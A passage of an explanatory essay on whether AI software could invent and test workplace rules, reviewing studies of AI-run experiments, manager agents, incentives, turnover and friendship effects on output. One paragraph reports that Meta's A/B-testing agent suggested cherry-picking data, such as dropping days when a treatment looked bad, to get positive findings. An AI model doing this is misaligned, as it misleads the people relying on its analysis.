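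A measure may also work in some conditions and fail in others, which statisticians call an interaction. When Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 repeat 154 psychology experiments, it recovered 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, according to *The AI interviewer*. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) showed that models which predict behaviour from written descriptions of a task can learn accidental patterns and, under new conditions, even predict the reverse of the true relationship. Any newly devised rule carries this risk because it is itself a new condition.

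Forecasts of this quality could shorten the list of things to try, though they could not replace a trial. A program with plausible grounds to discard ninety of a hundred seating plans would need about a month of trials instead of more than a year.

### AI systems that run studies on people

After generating an idea and forecasting its effect, software would still need to test it. By 2025, AI systems had started to design and run studies on human participants with little help.

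Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the empirical loop*, built a system of cooperating language-model agents that proposed hypotheses, calculated how many participants it needed, drafted a study on the recruitment site Prolific, analysed the answers and wrote the papers. The researchers supplied the tasks, which tested visual memory, the mental rotation of shapes and the vividness of mental images. They also checked the draft and launched it by hand, a step they said was technically unnecessary. The system produced three studies from one group of 288 people. The studies took an average of 17 hours and $114 of computing each, plus about $4,500 to pay the participants. All three found little or no relationship between the abilities they examined. The third study's finding is weak evidence because the system had calculated that it needed 566 participants and had only about half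 that number.

Those agents picked hypotheses about tasks that people had chosen, and they went through the loop of measuring and testing only once. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-Psych, a system that repeats the loop. It starts with a few published theories, each written as a short program that predicts what people will choose. It selects the questions on which the theories' predictions differ most and puts them to paid participants online. One agent then looks for places where the best theory fits the answers badly. Another writes new theories to fix those faults, and the theories that survive go into the next round.

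In one domain, 359 people judged which of two series of coin flips looked more random. In another, 1,659 people guessed which object a speaker meant by an ambiguous word. The system found theories that fitted the answers better than the ones it had started with. Prystawski and colleagues then ran a follow-up on the guessing task with 1,108 people, using an analysis they had fixed in advance. Two of the system's three new theories beat the best of the old ones.

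The researchers also checked whether the agents were just recalling textbooks. They generated artificial data from rules no psychologist holds, for example that a series looks more random the more heads it contains, and the system recovered those rules even more reliably than it recovered published theories. This is some of the best available evidence against the claim that language models can only return what people have already written. The setting was narrow, though. Every experiment followed a strict template, the questions came from a small and orderly set, and a university ethics board had approved the work. Participants answered for a few minutes and didn't have to live with the results.

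The closest commercial equivalent works on customers. The Chinese video company Kuaishou sells goods through its app and constantly adjusts how it recommends them. Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, describe a system that reads the company's past experiments, writes a new recommendation strategy with all its settings, and tests it on live users. Each test gets a score:

score = gains in the main measures − λ × losses in the protected measures

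The protected measures are ones the company doesn't want to damage, and λ sets how heavily a loss in them counts. While a strategy keeps improving, the agent fine-tunes its settings. When the gains level off or a protected measure falls, it looks for a different mechanism. It stores both failures and successes for later rounds. In live use it raised the value of sales by 4.829 per cent without harming any protected measure.

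The agent can already carry out most of the steps from measuring behaviour to giving orders. It can also devise new measures in a modest way, since it can change the mechanism as well as the settings. In principle, the same design would work with packers instead of shoppers and work rules instead of recommendations. In practice, shoppers seldom notice that they are part of a test, but packers who were banned from talking would notice at once and would discuss it with the packers who were free to talk.

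Meta uses such an agent differently. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026), in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, report that Meta at first hoped its testing agent would generate hypotheses and treatments automatically. Employees most often asked it to fetch results (45 per cent of requests), and people still decide what to launch. In a number of sessions, the agent also suggested ways to produce the positive findings that experimenters like, such as dropping the days on which a treatment had looked bad. Suppose a measure has no effect and the program can choose among twenty separate weeks of data. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, the chance that at least one week appears to show an effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Meta now audits sessions for this kind of search for favourable results. A management program that had to justify its own rules would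 need the same check, applied by somebody independent.

### Managing for months, within the rules

The evidence is least favourable on planning and memory. Older software could keep records for decades but could not use them to revise a plan expressed in words. Language models can, but they tend to lose track of what they are doing on long jobs, so Wehr and colleagues and the Kuaishou team both built separate stores of notes. Neither system had to keep a team of people working towards a goal while the goal and the team changed.

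*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Manager Agent" that would have to break a vague goal into tasks, assign them to suitable people or AI systems, monitor progress and clear bottlenecks, revise the plan when circumstances change, and keep the client informed. The paper names four unsolved problems: planning jobs whose parts depend on one another, balancing aims that change midway, coordinating teammates the agent has never worked with, and staying within rules written in ordinary language.

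They then tested manager agents based on GPT-5, the leading OpenAI model of the time, on 20 simulated projects such as an airline launch and a university accreditation. The workers were AI agents and simulated people. One version of the manager reasoned about its next move at every step. Another assigned every task at the start and left the team alone. A third, for comparison, had to take randomly chosen types of action. Scores run from 0 to 1.

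| How the manager worked | Goals achieved | Rules followed |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.135 | 0.432 |
| Reasoning at each step | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| Assigning everything at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |

The manager that reasoned at every step achieved less than the one that assigned the work and then stopped managing. It was also slower, because tasks queued for simulated people. It did follow rules better, particularly on projects with many documents and audits. Masters and colleagues concluded that a manager's intervention can sometimes do harm.

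These scores are poor, but they bear only partly on whether software can devise new measures, because none of the five duties is to find out what makes workers more productive. The study tests whether an agent can run a project, which a program must do to carry out a new rule over months but not to think of one. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and in the same tests it planned far more actively than its predecessor, GPT-4.1. More recent work with AI workers suggests that the manager's ability matters a great deal. Liu (2026), in *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, had one model direct another in fixing software faults. A stronger model in charge raised the weaker one's success rate from 51 to 62 per cent on 200 problems, while on a smaller set a manager no better than its worker slightly lowered it. Liu suspects that training is the cause, since developers train models to do whole jobs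 alone, with little practice in delegating. For human staff, the record of Luna, the language-model agent that managed the San Francisco shop, is more informative than either simulation.

The last requirement is judgement of law and custom. A scheduler from 2010 could obey a limit on working hours once a programmer had coded it, but it could not read a statute or recognise an unlawful workplace rule that nobody had thought to forbid. The talking ban, for example, could lead to a court case against the warehouse, because United States labour law protects most private-sector employees who discuss pay and conditions with each other. A current language model can explain this when asked, but it is much less certain that it will raise the point unasked during a task with a productivity target. A score of 0.589 for following rules would be unacceptable in a human manager, and Meta's agent offered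 to discard inconvenient data even though it had access to guidance that experts had checked. Prystawski, Wehr and their colleagues left ethical approval to people, and any employer would be wise to do the same.

### Has the breakthrough already happened?

The claim that inventing new measures needed a breakthrough was correct when Brain published *Manna* in 2003. No program then could have thought of the trade, put it into words or guessed how packers would respond. Language models, not data mining, have since largely filled those gaps, and Masters and colleagues themselves credit recent breakthroughs in them with making a managing agent feasible.

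The view was right that a breakthrough was needed, but most of it has now arrived, and there is little reason to think employers must wait for another. Models generate workplace rules easily and forecast their effects well enough to choose between them, and agents have run experiments on thousands of people. It is still doubtful whether one system can do all of this with the same group of employees for months without losing track, drawing false conclusions from its own data or breaking the law. None of the systems described here has done so. The Kuaishou agent comes nearest, but it worked with shoppers, who are easier to manage than staff.

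Those doubts are a strong objection to a program that runs a warehouse entirely alone, but a much weaker one if a person reads each proposal, rejects the unlawful ones and approves the trials, because the program would still have generated the rule. That review might take a manager an afternoon a week.

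## The view that the limits are measurement and people, not AI

People who hold either of the first two views assume that the employer wants more items packed. Those who hold a third view doubt this, because employers also value careful work, help for new colleagues and workers who stay, and they record these things badly or not at all. Workers also change their behaviour once software manages them. A better optimiser aimed at the number of items packed would raise that number further, but this might do the warehouse little good.

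*Artificial Intelligence in Human Resources Management* comes close to this view. It lists four obstacles to using data science on staff: the complexity of the subject, small data sets, legal and ethical constraints, and the risk that employees react badly to decisions based on algorithms. A more capable model would not fully remove any of them, though the paper proposes practical ways to deal with them.

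### Paying for the part that software counts

Economists have had a theory of this problem since Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In its simplest form there are two tasks, and

pay = a + b × measured output

where a is a fixed wage and b is a bonus for each unit. Effort is tiring whichever task it goes to, so more effort on one task makes the other more of a burden. Raising b makes people work harder, but it also draws effort away from the unmeasured task.

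In the warehouse, the software counts items packed but doesn't record the time a packer spends teaching a newcomer. Suppose a packer works eight hours a day. Helping is worth $10 an hour to the packer at first, and this falls by $5 for every hour already spent on it. An hour of packing produces 100 items, so a bonus of b dollars per item earns the packer 100b dollars an hour. The packer helps for h hours, until 10 − 5h = 100b, which gives h = 2 − 20b. Suppose also that each hour of help eventually adds 150 items to the newcomer's output, because the newcomer learns faster.

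| Bonus per item | Hours of help | Packer's own items | Newcomer's extra items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 600 | 300 | 900 |
| 5 cents | 1 | 700 | 150 | 850 |
| 10 cents | 0 | 800 | 0 | 800 |

The packer's count rises by a third while the true total falls by a ninth. The example leaves out the extra effort a bonus would encourage, and that effort could reverse the result if help were worth less. Software that dismisses the slowest packers can have the same effect without paying a bonus, because each item packed improves a packer's chance of keeping the job, which works like a positive b.

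For two tasks, one of them unmeasurable, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus amounts to

b = (value of measured effort − value of the unmeasured effort it displaces) / (1 + an allowance for risk)

The allowance grows with the error in the measure and with workers' dislike of uncertain pay. In the example, an hour of packing is worth 100 items but displaces help worth 150, so the warehouse should pay no bonus.

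Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved that a fixed wage can be best even if workers respond strongly to money and don't mind risk. The proof assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and don't care how the employer divides it between tasks. Any bonus for the measured task, however small, then gives them a reason to drop the unmeasured task completely, and if the job is worthless without that task, the employer gets nothing of value. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought this helped to explain why piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing, and why employers who use them often check quality carefully. They warned against rewarding individual projects when people also contribute to a team in ways that are hard to assess.

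### Where a ban on talk would pay

The same paper deals with private activities at work, which can include talking. It assumes that an employer can ban an activity, such as personal phone calls, more easily than ration it. Workers who are free to talk will do so until another minute of talk is worth less to them than the reward for working that minute. The employer should allow this if the talk is worth more to the worker than the lost output is worth to the firm, because people will accept lower pay for a more pleasant job.

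Suppose an hour of packing is worth $15 to the warehouse, and t hours of talking are worth 20t − 10t² dollars to a packer. If the packer earns only $5 for an extra hour of packing, they talk for 45 minutes. The talking is worth $9.38 to the packer but costs $11.25 in output, so the warehouse should ban it. If the packer earns $12 for the extra hour, they talk for 24 minutes, which are worth $6.40 to them and cost $6.00 in output, so the warehouse should allow it.

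Employers therefore have more reason to restrict workers when output is hard to measure, because they can't rely on rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom explained the rigid rules of bureaucracies this way, and limits on communication were one of their examples. The story in *Manna* fits this explanation poorly, because packing is easy to count, so a warehouse could reward the count and let people talk. A ban on talking makes more sense in jobs where output is poorly recorded, but those are the jobs where a program would have the least data to discover that a ban helped. The calculation also treats talk purely as a private pleasure, whereas a real ban would stop packers from teaching newcomers too.

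### What an extra leaver costs

In the imaginary warehouse where friends slowed each other down, separating them added 480 items a day, or 120,000 over a year of 250 working days. But some packers might dislike working alone enough to leave. If each replacement takes 50 eight-hour days to learn the job and packs 40 items an hour below standard during that time, each extra leaver reduces output by 50 × 8 × 40 = 16,000 items. The gain disappears when 120,000 / 16,000 = 7.5 more people leave each year, in a staff of 20. If recruiting a replacement costs the equivalent of another 4,000 items, six extra leavers cancel the gain.

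A program scored weekly would never detect this by comparing seatings. With 7.5 extra leavers a year, an average of 1.5 replacements are learning at any time, and together they reduce output by 480 items a day, back to the 15,520 packed before the separation. If the program then returns to mixed seating for a week as a check, the replacements are still slow, friends slow each other down again, and output drops to 15,040. The program would calculate that separation still added 480 items a day, although the warehouse was packing no more with friends apart than it had at the start.

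Whether 7.5 is a large number depends on how many people leave anyway. Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, reported that 6 per cent of line operators left a Chinese mobile-phone factory every month, or about 14 a year in a staff of 20. Moon, Bergemann and colleagues (2019), in *Manufacturing Productivity with Worker Turnover*, found turnover above 300 per cent a year at Chinese electronics plants, or more than 60 leavers a year for the same size of staff. It also depends on how far friends at work keep people in a job, which needs separate evidence.

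Some of the damage from turnover takes years to appear. *The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover* (Moon, Loyalka and colleagues, 2022) followed nearly 50 million mobile devices through four years of use and traced each one to the assembly line and week in which it was made. For each extra percentage point of workers who quit a line in a week, repairs and replacements rose by 0.74 to 0.79 per cent. Devices made in the high-turnover weeks after payday failed 10.2 per cent more often than those made just before payday, when the fewest workers quit. The manufacturer's stringent tests had missed these faults, so a weekly output score would have missed them too.

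Turnover is cheaper in some other workplaces. Kuhn and Yu (2021), in *How Costly Is Turnover?*, studied daily sales in small retail teams. Even counting less obvious costs, such as the drop in morale after a colleague announces a departure, they found that 10 per cent more turnover cost only about as much as a 0.6 per cent wage rise. If costs grow in proportion, turnover would have to rise by about half to cancel the 3.1 per cent gain from separating friends. At the phone factory's turnover rate, 7.5 extra leavers would also be a rise of about half. So the turnover objection is serious if isolation drives many people out, but a slight increase would leave most of the gain intact.

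### Hidden methods on a factory floor

The calculation assumes that the people who stay will work as the records suggest. Bernstein's study gives good reason to doubt that. The factory he studied employed 14,000 people, and its managers had designed it so that they could see everything, with clear views across floors as long as several football fields and coloured hats to show each person's role. For a month, three students who had grown up in China worked on the lines without telling their colleagues that they were researchers, and gathered about 800 hours of observations.

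The students' colleagues taught them faster ways of working, then warned them not to use these when managers were near. One job involved fixing barcode stickers to metal covers, fitting the covers to circuit boards and scanning the codes. The official procedure was to handle the covers one by one and scan the codes at the end. Workers instead scanned the stickers on the roll, and one student judged their way of applying them to be at least four times faster. When a manager approached, everyone returned to the official procedure and the line slowed down.

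The records were also unreliable. One employee always wrote 240 units an hour on a line's whiteboard, apparently without looking at the computer's count. Stations that officially had one operator often had two, and the extra people left the line when visitors came. A program that learned from these records would have overestimated how steadily the line ran and how much one person could do. The workers said that explaining a better method to managers took too much effort, and that they lacked the data to prove it worked. They weren't hiding the methods to protect a bonus, because they earned a flat rate per shift.

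Bernstein then ran an experiment. He had planned to make the lines more visible, but when engineers hung a curtain between two of them, an operator remarked that workers could be much more productive with curtains all around. He instead tried her idea, which nobody had suggested to management.

He randomly chose two production lines, each with a day and a night shift, and kept them behind curtains for five months in 2009. The other 28 line-shifts had no curtains. Output on the curtained lines rose from an average of 216 to 240 defect-free units an hour, while the others stayed at about 218. Estimates that allow for lasting differences between lines put the gain lower, at 15 to 17 units, or 7 to 8 per cent. The night shift thought the curtains were for the day shift's benefit, yet it improved too, so the workers probably weren't just responding to researchers' attention. However, only two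 lines had curtains, so something particular to them could have affected the size of the gain.

Behind the curtains, operators moved between stations to clear bottlenecks, learned each other's jobs and had someone translate the English error messages on their computers. These lines also became the loudest, "with the most talking inside". Bernstein didn't test talking separately from privacy, so we can't credit the gain to conversation. But a rule that kept these operators apart would have prevented much of what they did to raise output.

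The experiment is weaker evidence against measuring output. Computers still counted every unit made behind the curtain, and company analysts noticed the improvement after about a month. The workers had hidden their methods because managers objected to departures from written procedure. A program that assessed workers only by their output would not have penalised those departures and might have preserved the better methods, whereas one that dictates each step, as Manna does, would have suppressed them.

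### Pushing back and drifting back

Some workers resist openly, and this can improve the software. *The rise of the bot boss* (Hill, 2026) describes a study that Jason Thatcher and four co-authors published in *MIS Quarterly* in January 2026. They analysed weeks of public debate over ClueBot, a program that began removing vandalism from Wikipedia in 2010. It caught about 70 per cent of vandalism at the time but could overrule the edits of well-meaning contributors. Contributors complained to the committee that approved such bots. The developers then refined ClueBot's rules, limited its authority and created a way to appeal, and its error rate fell.

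But these contributors were volunteers who could stop editing without losing income, and they had a committee that would listen to them. Packers who complained about their seating might have neither advantage, and a program that dismissed their complaints would lose the kind of information that improved ClueBot.

Employees may resist more quietly. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers for about 90 minutes each. Only five worked under software in what the study calls a manager's role, where people had to follow its output or justify departing from it. One, who worked for a chain with automated scheduling, said that staff followed the system for a while after an inspector's visit and then went back to doing what they preferred. The same worker missed contact with managers and colleagues, saying there was "so much less interaction". A supply-chain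 analyst complained instead that people who ignored the system disrupted everybody else's work. Five interviews are too few to establish how common any of this is, but they show how a program's results could be misleading. If packers ignored a seating plan half the time, separation would appear to add only 240 items a day.

Position data would expose packers who sat in the wrong place, but other resistance looks like obedience. In *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), Cheon and Erickson studied workers in warehouses that track labour and set productivity rates. They describe "work games", which people invent to get through tedious work, and three forms of resistance. In two forms workers outwardly consent, either actively or passively, and only in the third do they openly refuse. Lee and colleagues summarise the study as finding that workers undermined the metrics while appearing to comply.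 A perfect record of compliance is therefore poor evidence that people are working as the employer intended.

### Measuring more, over a longer time

Defenders of the software can reply that most of these losses show up in data. Moon and colleagues found the link between turnover and faulty devices by joining staffing records to repair records, which is data mining over a longer period. Once a company knows the size of that link, its software can count the expected repairs against a policy as soon as people start to quit, without waiting four years. The warehouse could likewise score its program on a year's output, minus 16,000 items for each worker who leaves. It could also record who sat beside each newcomer and how quickly the newcomer learned, which would capture some of the help that the packing count misses.

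A program with such an objective might treat workers better solely because doing so served that objective. In the published version of their study, Moon, Bergemann and colleagues (2023) modelled workers' decisions to quit together with the firm's weekly planning. They estimated that a workforce less prone to leave would cut variable production costs by 4.5 per cent, or $928 million for the product they studied, partly because turnover weakens relationships and knowledge-sharing between people on a line. The savings justified higher wages, even for less skilled workers.

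The reply is sound, but measuring the effect on resignations takes far more data than measuring the gain from separation, which one warehouse can do well enough in 20 working days. Suppose that 14 people normally leave each year and that they decide independently. The difference in yearly leavers between one warehouse with separation and one without would then have a standard error of about 6, nearly as large as the 7.5 extra leavers the program needs to detect. With ten warehouses under each policy, the standard error would fall to about 2, and the program could detect the effect reliably. A large chain could therefore learn how many extra resignations isolation causes in about a year, while a single warehouse might never learn it. Better AI would help somewhat by supplying forecasts from other workplaces, but it wouldn't give a warehouse of 20 people more resignations to study.

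Measuring more also doesn't solve the multitask problem. If the warehouse starts rewarding packers for helping newcomers, they have a reason to help where it will be recorded and to neglect whatever still isn't. A more powerful optimiser would make this worse if people gave it an incomplete score, because it would be better at finding ways to raise that score.

Employers can still use the software despite these limits. On this view, the limits determine whether separation is good for the business, but employers can keep a policy that isn't, as the American bank did with its staggered breaks. The gain from separation appears in the first month's figures, while much of the loss comes later and is recorded under other headings.

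Workers with few other job options may also comply and stay. The extra departures would then not happen, and separating the packers could be profitable even over several years. The packers would suffer most of the harm from being isolated, and a program with perfect records of output, quality and turnover could still recommend separating them.

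## Would keeping workers apart raise output?

The figure of 6 items an hour lost in the imaginary warehouse is based on a real trial, in which a computer reshuffled a factory's workers every day for five months. Few studies come closer to testing the policy in *Manna*. The trial found that people produced more when they worked away from their friends. Most other researchers have tested the opposite policy, bringing colleagues together, and some found that this also raised output.

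### Friends at the filleting table

Park (2019), in *Socializing at Work*, studied women who fillet fish at a seafood-processing plant in Vietnam. They stand at tables in three rooms, usually four to a table. The plant inspects and weighs each woman's trays, so its records show how much acceptable fish she produced. Before the trial, Park asked the women to name their friends in the room, and most named three to five. At that time the women chose their own places each morning, and they worked beside a friend more than half the time. From August to December 2014, a program assigned the places at random each day, and staff from the personnel office visited the rooms to check that each woman stood in her assigned place.

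Because the places were random, he could compare each woman's output on days when a friend was near with her output on other days, over 5,731 individual working days. When a friend stood beside her, she produced 5.6 per cent less per hour, give or take about 2 percentage points. A friend directly or diagonally across the table made no measurable difference.

The women wore face masks, which made it hard to talk except at very close range but didn't stop them from watching each other. If friends had slowed each other down by example, a friend across the table should have had an effect too. Park therefore thought conversation was the likely cause, although nobody recorded how much the women talked.

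The loss also varied widely between people. Women who scored well above average on a conscientiousness questionnaire lost 1.6 per cent when they worked beside a friend, while those who scored well below average lost 9.4 per cent. So a program that estimated the effect separately for each pair could get much of the gain by moving relatively few people.

A program that simply compared output before and after the random seating began would have overestimated the effect of separating friends about fivefold. Average output at the plant jumped by about 10 per cent, while the share of time that women spent beside a friend fell from just over half to about a fifth. Given the 5.6 per cent effect of sitting beside a friend, the change in seating explains a rise of about 2 per cent. Something else produced the rest, and Park warns that people may work harder when they know that someone is studying them.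 Keeping every pair of friends apart would have raised output by roughly 3 per cent compared with letting the women choose their places.

### Who pays for the conversation

The plant pays a base wage for each day a woman comes to work, plus a piece rate for each kilogram she fillets. A woman who slows down to talk therefore earns less. Park found that hourly pay fell by about 4 per cent when a woman worked beside a friend.

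Since output fell by 5.6 per cent and pay by 4.3 per cent, the plant's labour cost per kilogram rose by a factor of 0.957 / 0.944, or about 1.4 per cent. It would have risen by 5.9 per cent under a fixed wage and not at all under a pure piece rate. The workers therefore bore most of the cost of their talking through lower pay, though the plant still lost any profit it would have made on the lost output. Separating friends would have improved a program's score much less if the program were scored on labour cost per kilogram rather than on kilograms per hour.

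Park also estimated how much the women valued working next to friends, based on how often they did so when free to choose and how much pay they lost by it. The median worker was willing to give up 4.5 per cent of her wage to work next to friends, slightly more than she actually lost. Thirteen of the 98 women in this calculation put a negative value on it. The estimate assumes that the women knew how much pay they lost by talking, which Park couldn't check. If the estimate is about right, separation raised the typical woman's pay slightly, but by no more than she valued her friends' company.

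Keeping friends apart might also lead to more absences and resignations. Park suggests that the plant may have had fewer of both before the trial because friends could work together. Only four women left during the trial, too few to show whether separation made anyone leave.

### Friends who pick at different speeds

Keeping workers apart doesn't always raise output in manual work paid by the piece. *Social Incentives in the Workplace* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2010) studied fruit pickers from eight Eastern European countries on a large British farm. The farm paid them by the kilogram, and each picked a separate row in a field of 40 to 50 people.

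On average, pickers were as productive with friends in the field as without them, because two opposite effects cancelled out. Bandiera and colleagues found these effects by comparing each picker's usual speed with that of the friends present. Pickers with a faster friend nearby picked about 10 per cent more than they did without friends, and those who were faster than their friends picked about 10 per cent less.

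The likely reason is that pickers move along their rows as they work. Two friends can talk only while they stay level, so the faster one slows down, the slower one speeds up, or both. The fish workers stood still and could chat at any speed. Park looked for the same pattern among them and didn't find it. A worker's output fell by 4.6 per cent beside a fast friend and 7.3 per cent beside a slow one.

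On the farm, whether separating friends would raise output depended on who was friends with whom. Suppose one friend picks 10 kilograms an hour alone and the other picks 8. Together they would pick 9 and 8.8, a loss of 0.2 kilograms. If the fast picker has two such slower friends, the three together would pick 9, 8.8 and 8.8, a gain of 0.6. Bandiera and colleagues added up the effects across the whole workforce and found that keeping friends together at all times would have raised productivity by 2.6 per cent over the actual arrangement. It would also have made it harder to move pickers between fields during the day.

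This evidence is weaker than Park's because the researchers didn't assign workers at random. A manager sent pickers to fields each day based on how much fruit was ripe and what the supermarkets had ordered. Bandiera and colleagues argued from their data that these decisions were unrelated to how productive a picker would be that day. If they were right, a program that estimated a single average effect of friendship on this farm would have found nothing worth changing, but one that compared pairs would have kept some friends together and separated others.

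### Shared breaks at the bank

The American bank whose staggered breaks kept friends apart also tried shared breaks. Waber and his colleagues measured four call-centre teams with badges for six weeks, then had two of the teams take their 15-minute breaks together. They let the change settle for three months and then measured again.

The badges showed that people's circles of contacts had become more tightly knit. The measure rose by 0.19 from an average of 1.07, about half a standard deviation. The new timetable probably changed who talked to whom, but the thesis doesn't show that it made anyone more productive, because the bank had not yet released the call times for the second period. Managers were confident that performance had improved and forecast a gain of $15 million a year from changing the breaks at all their call centres, but Waber could not validate that figure.

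If the link he had found between tighter circles and shorter calls was causal, a rise of 0.19 in tightness would shorten the average call by roughly 10 seconds, or 4 per cent.

Later accounts give larger and inconsistent figures. Alex Pentland, who supervised the thesis, wrote in Harvard Business Review that call times fell by 8 per cent overall and by more than 20 per cent in the weaker teams. Discover reported that the teams with shared breaks were 15 to 20 per cent more productive, and Humanyze, which sells the badges, advertises 23 per cent in *A U.S. Bank Improves Call Center Productivity and Employee Retention*. Even if the bank's records support one of these numbers, two teams are too few to rule out other causes, such as a better supervisor or an easier mix of calls. Teams picked out as weak also tend to improve anyway, because their poor results were partly bad luck. The bank's experience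 is good evidence that a timetable can create or prevent contact, but it doesn't reliably show how much that contact affects output.

A trial at two car-insurance call centres did measure performance before and after. In *Exploring Relationship between Face-to-Face Interaction and Team Performance Using Wearable Sensor Badges*, Watanabe, Ishibashi and Yano (2014) used badge data to find the staff who had the least contact with others, and asked supervisors at one centre to talk to them. Over two weeks, calls handled per hour at that centre rose 11 per cent, from 2.73 to 3.03. At the other centre, which carried on as usual, the rate went from 2.19 to 2.18.

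The people who received more of the supervisors' attention did no better than their colleagues. Watanabe and colleagues inferred that the benefit came from the group being better connected. A program that credited each conversation only to the two people in it would have missed such a benefit. But the supervisors knew the aim was to raise performance, so they may have encouraged everyone to work faster. The study also covered only one centre for two weeks, which is too little evidence to be conclusive.

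The kind of record also matters. *Mining Face-to-Face Interaction Networks Using Sociometric Badges* (Wu, Waber and colleagues, 2008) studied IT staff who wore badges for a month while they configured computer systems for customers. Those with tightly knit circles of contacts were more productive, especially on complex tasks. The link was much stronger when the researchers counted conversations than when they counted only physical closeness, though they couldn't firmly establish which caused which. If conversation was the cause, a program with only a log of positions would tend to underestimate its benefits, even though positions alone were enough to reveal the loss of output at the fish plant.

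### Conversations about selling

The best evidence that talk between workers can raise output comes from a call centre where agents sell television, telephone and internet packages. The phone system distributed calls at random within each division, but *Workplace Knowledge Flows* (Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, 2020) reports that an agent three-quarters of the way up the ranking earned about 48 per cent more revenue per call than one a quarter of the way up. Many agents attributed the difference to knowledge, such as which products to combine and how to answer a customer's objections.

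For four weeks in the summer of 2017, all 653 agents in two offices had a randomly chosen partner. The researchers randomly divided the agents into four groups, keeping those with the same manager together. In one group, partners filled in a worksheet about their difficult calls, asked each other for advice and wrote it down. If they completed it, the firm gave them a free lunch together, where they could keep talking. Another group had no worksheets but could win prizes worth about $50 for raising the pair's joint sales. A third group had both, and the last had only a partner and a public display of the pair's results.

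| What partners received | Agents (managers) | Revenue per call during the four weeks | Over the next 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worksheets and lunch | 158 (13) | Up 24% | 18 to 21% higher at the end |
| Prizes | 135 (12) | Up 13% | No clear gain |
| Both | 174 (14) | Up about as much as with worksheets alone | 18 to 21% higher at the end |
| Neither | 186 (13) | No change | Comparison group |

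The lasting gains suggest that agents learned something, whereas the prizes only made them try harder for a while. Agents also gained more when their partner was a strong seller, as one would expect if partners were sharing knowledge. Revenue per hour rose too, so the meetings brought in more than the firm lost in missed calls. The researchers found that the results did not come from weaker agents leaving.

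The length of the trial affected which policy looked best. Prizes raised sales sharply in the first week, and conversations clearly did better than prizes only from the second. A program that compared the options on a few days' sales might have chosen the prizes, even though their effect disappeared as soon as the firm stopped offering them.

This trial offers less support for ordinary chat. Agents in the last group were free to talk to their partners, and the firm told them it wanted to encourage discussion, but their sales didn't change. One agent who did have a worksheet said that an "intimidation factor" had previously stopped her from asking colleagues for help. The worksheets helped by giving agents questions and a reason to ask them. A program that controlled only seats and breaks could have put a weak seller next to a strong one, but it could not have written the worksheet, which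 required devising in the sense used earlier. The firm's sales leaders hadn't predicted the result, since they expected joint prizes to get people to share what they knew.

### Picnics and resignations

Belot and Hakimov (2026), in *The Value of Bonding at Work*, tested socialising unrelated to work at a company that makes small loans through about 100 offices across Kyrgyzstan. Its loan officers earn a modest salary plus bonuses for individual results and compete with one another for clients. More than half of recruits leave within a year. Between May and July 2023, a randomly chosen half of the offices each held six subsidised social events, which staff picked from a list that included picnics, film nights and a singing competition.

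Loan officers in these offices reported more close friends at work and a friendlier atmosphere. Their individual productivity, which the company calculates from the size and quality of each officer's loans, didn't change measurably. In July it was an estimated 1 per cent lower than in the other offices, with a range of error from about 6 per cent lower to 4 per cent higher. The trial could therefore have missed an average loss as large as the one Park found when people worked beside a friend.

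However, fewer people left the offices with events. By the end of July, turnover there was 4.1 percentage points lower, against a baseline of 9 per cent. By October it was 4.5 points lower, against 13 per cent. In February the gap was 3.1 points, against 26 per cent, and could easily have arisen by chance. The events may have delayed some departures without preventing them.

The offices also did better in a company contest that scored whole offices. In July they ranked about 19 places higher, among roughly 100 teams, than they otherwise would have. Part of that month's score depended on how many incomplete loan applications the auditors found, so careful paperwork helped the whole office but did little for an officer's own bonus. The gain disappeared in August and September and partly returned in October. Belot and Hakimov reported that the July contest result still held after they corrected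 for testing several outcomes, but they didn't report this for turnover.

It is also unclear how much friendship contributed. Officers in the offices that held events became more willing to do unpaid work for the company, so some of them may have stayed because they were grateful to the company for paying for a picnic.

Even so, the size of the effect is relevant to the packers, because a rise of about half in departures could cancel the gain from separating them. In October, departures were 53 per cent higher in one group of offices than in the other (13 per cent against 8.5). By February the difference was only 14 per cent. These numbers can't predict what would happen in a warehouse, because taking friends away from packers is not simply the reverse of giving loan officers a picnic. But they make it plausible that social contact could affect turnover enough to reverse the result, at least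 for a few months.

### When a program would choose talk

These results conflict much less than they seem to, because conversation reduces output immediately, while any benefits come later. Suppose one packer spends half an hour showing another a better way to fold boxes. If each normally packs 100 items an hour, the lesson reduces their combined output by 100 items. If the second packer then packs 2 more items an hour, it takes 50 hours, or just over six eight-hour days, to make up the loss. A program that measured the lesson's effect after a five-day week would record a loss of 20 items, but after 20 working days it would record a gain of 220.

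If the second packer has nothing to learn, the half-hour is a loss over any period. This is probably true of much of the work at the fish plant, where the women filleted alone, repeated the same task all day and had done similar work for almost three years on average. The gap in skill between a worker a quarter of the way up the ranking and one three-quarters of the way up was about 15 per cent, compared with 48 per cent in revenue per call among the sales agents. A program could calculate such gaps from its own records and use them as a first clue to where talk might raise output. It would still need to run a trial, because a large gap can reflect talent or dexterity that workers can't pass on by talking.

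Separation is most likely to raise the score where people work alone on repetitive tasks and the employer counts their output by the hour. Letting workers talk is more likely to raise it where they know useful things that their colleagues don't, where one person's careful work benefits the whole group, or where replacing people is expensive. Many jobs combine these features, so a warehouse might do best by separating experienced packers who are friends while placing each newcomer beside someone who can teach them.

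Changing the software's objective can reverse its recommendation, even within one workplace. In the Kyrgyz offices, a program scored on each officer's loans would have measured no return from the events and cancelled them to save money. If its score had included resignations up to October, it might well have kept the events.

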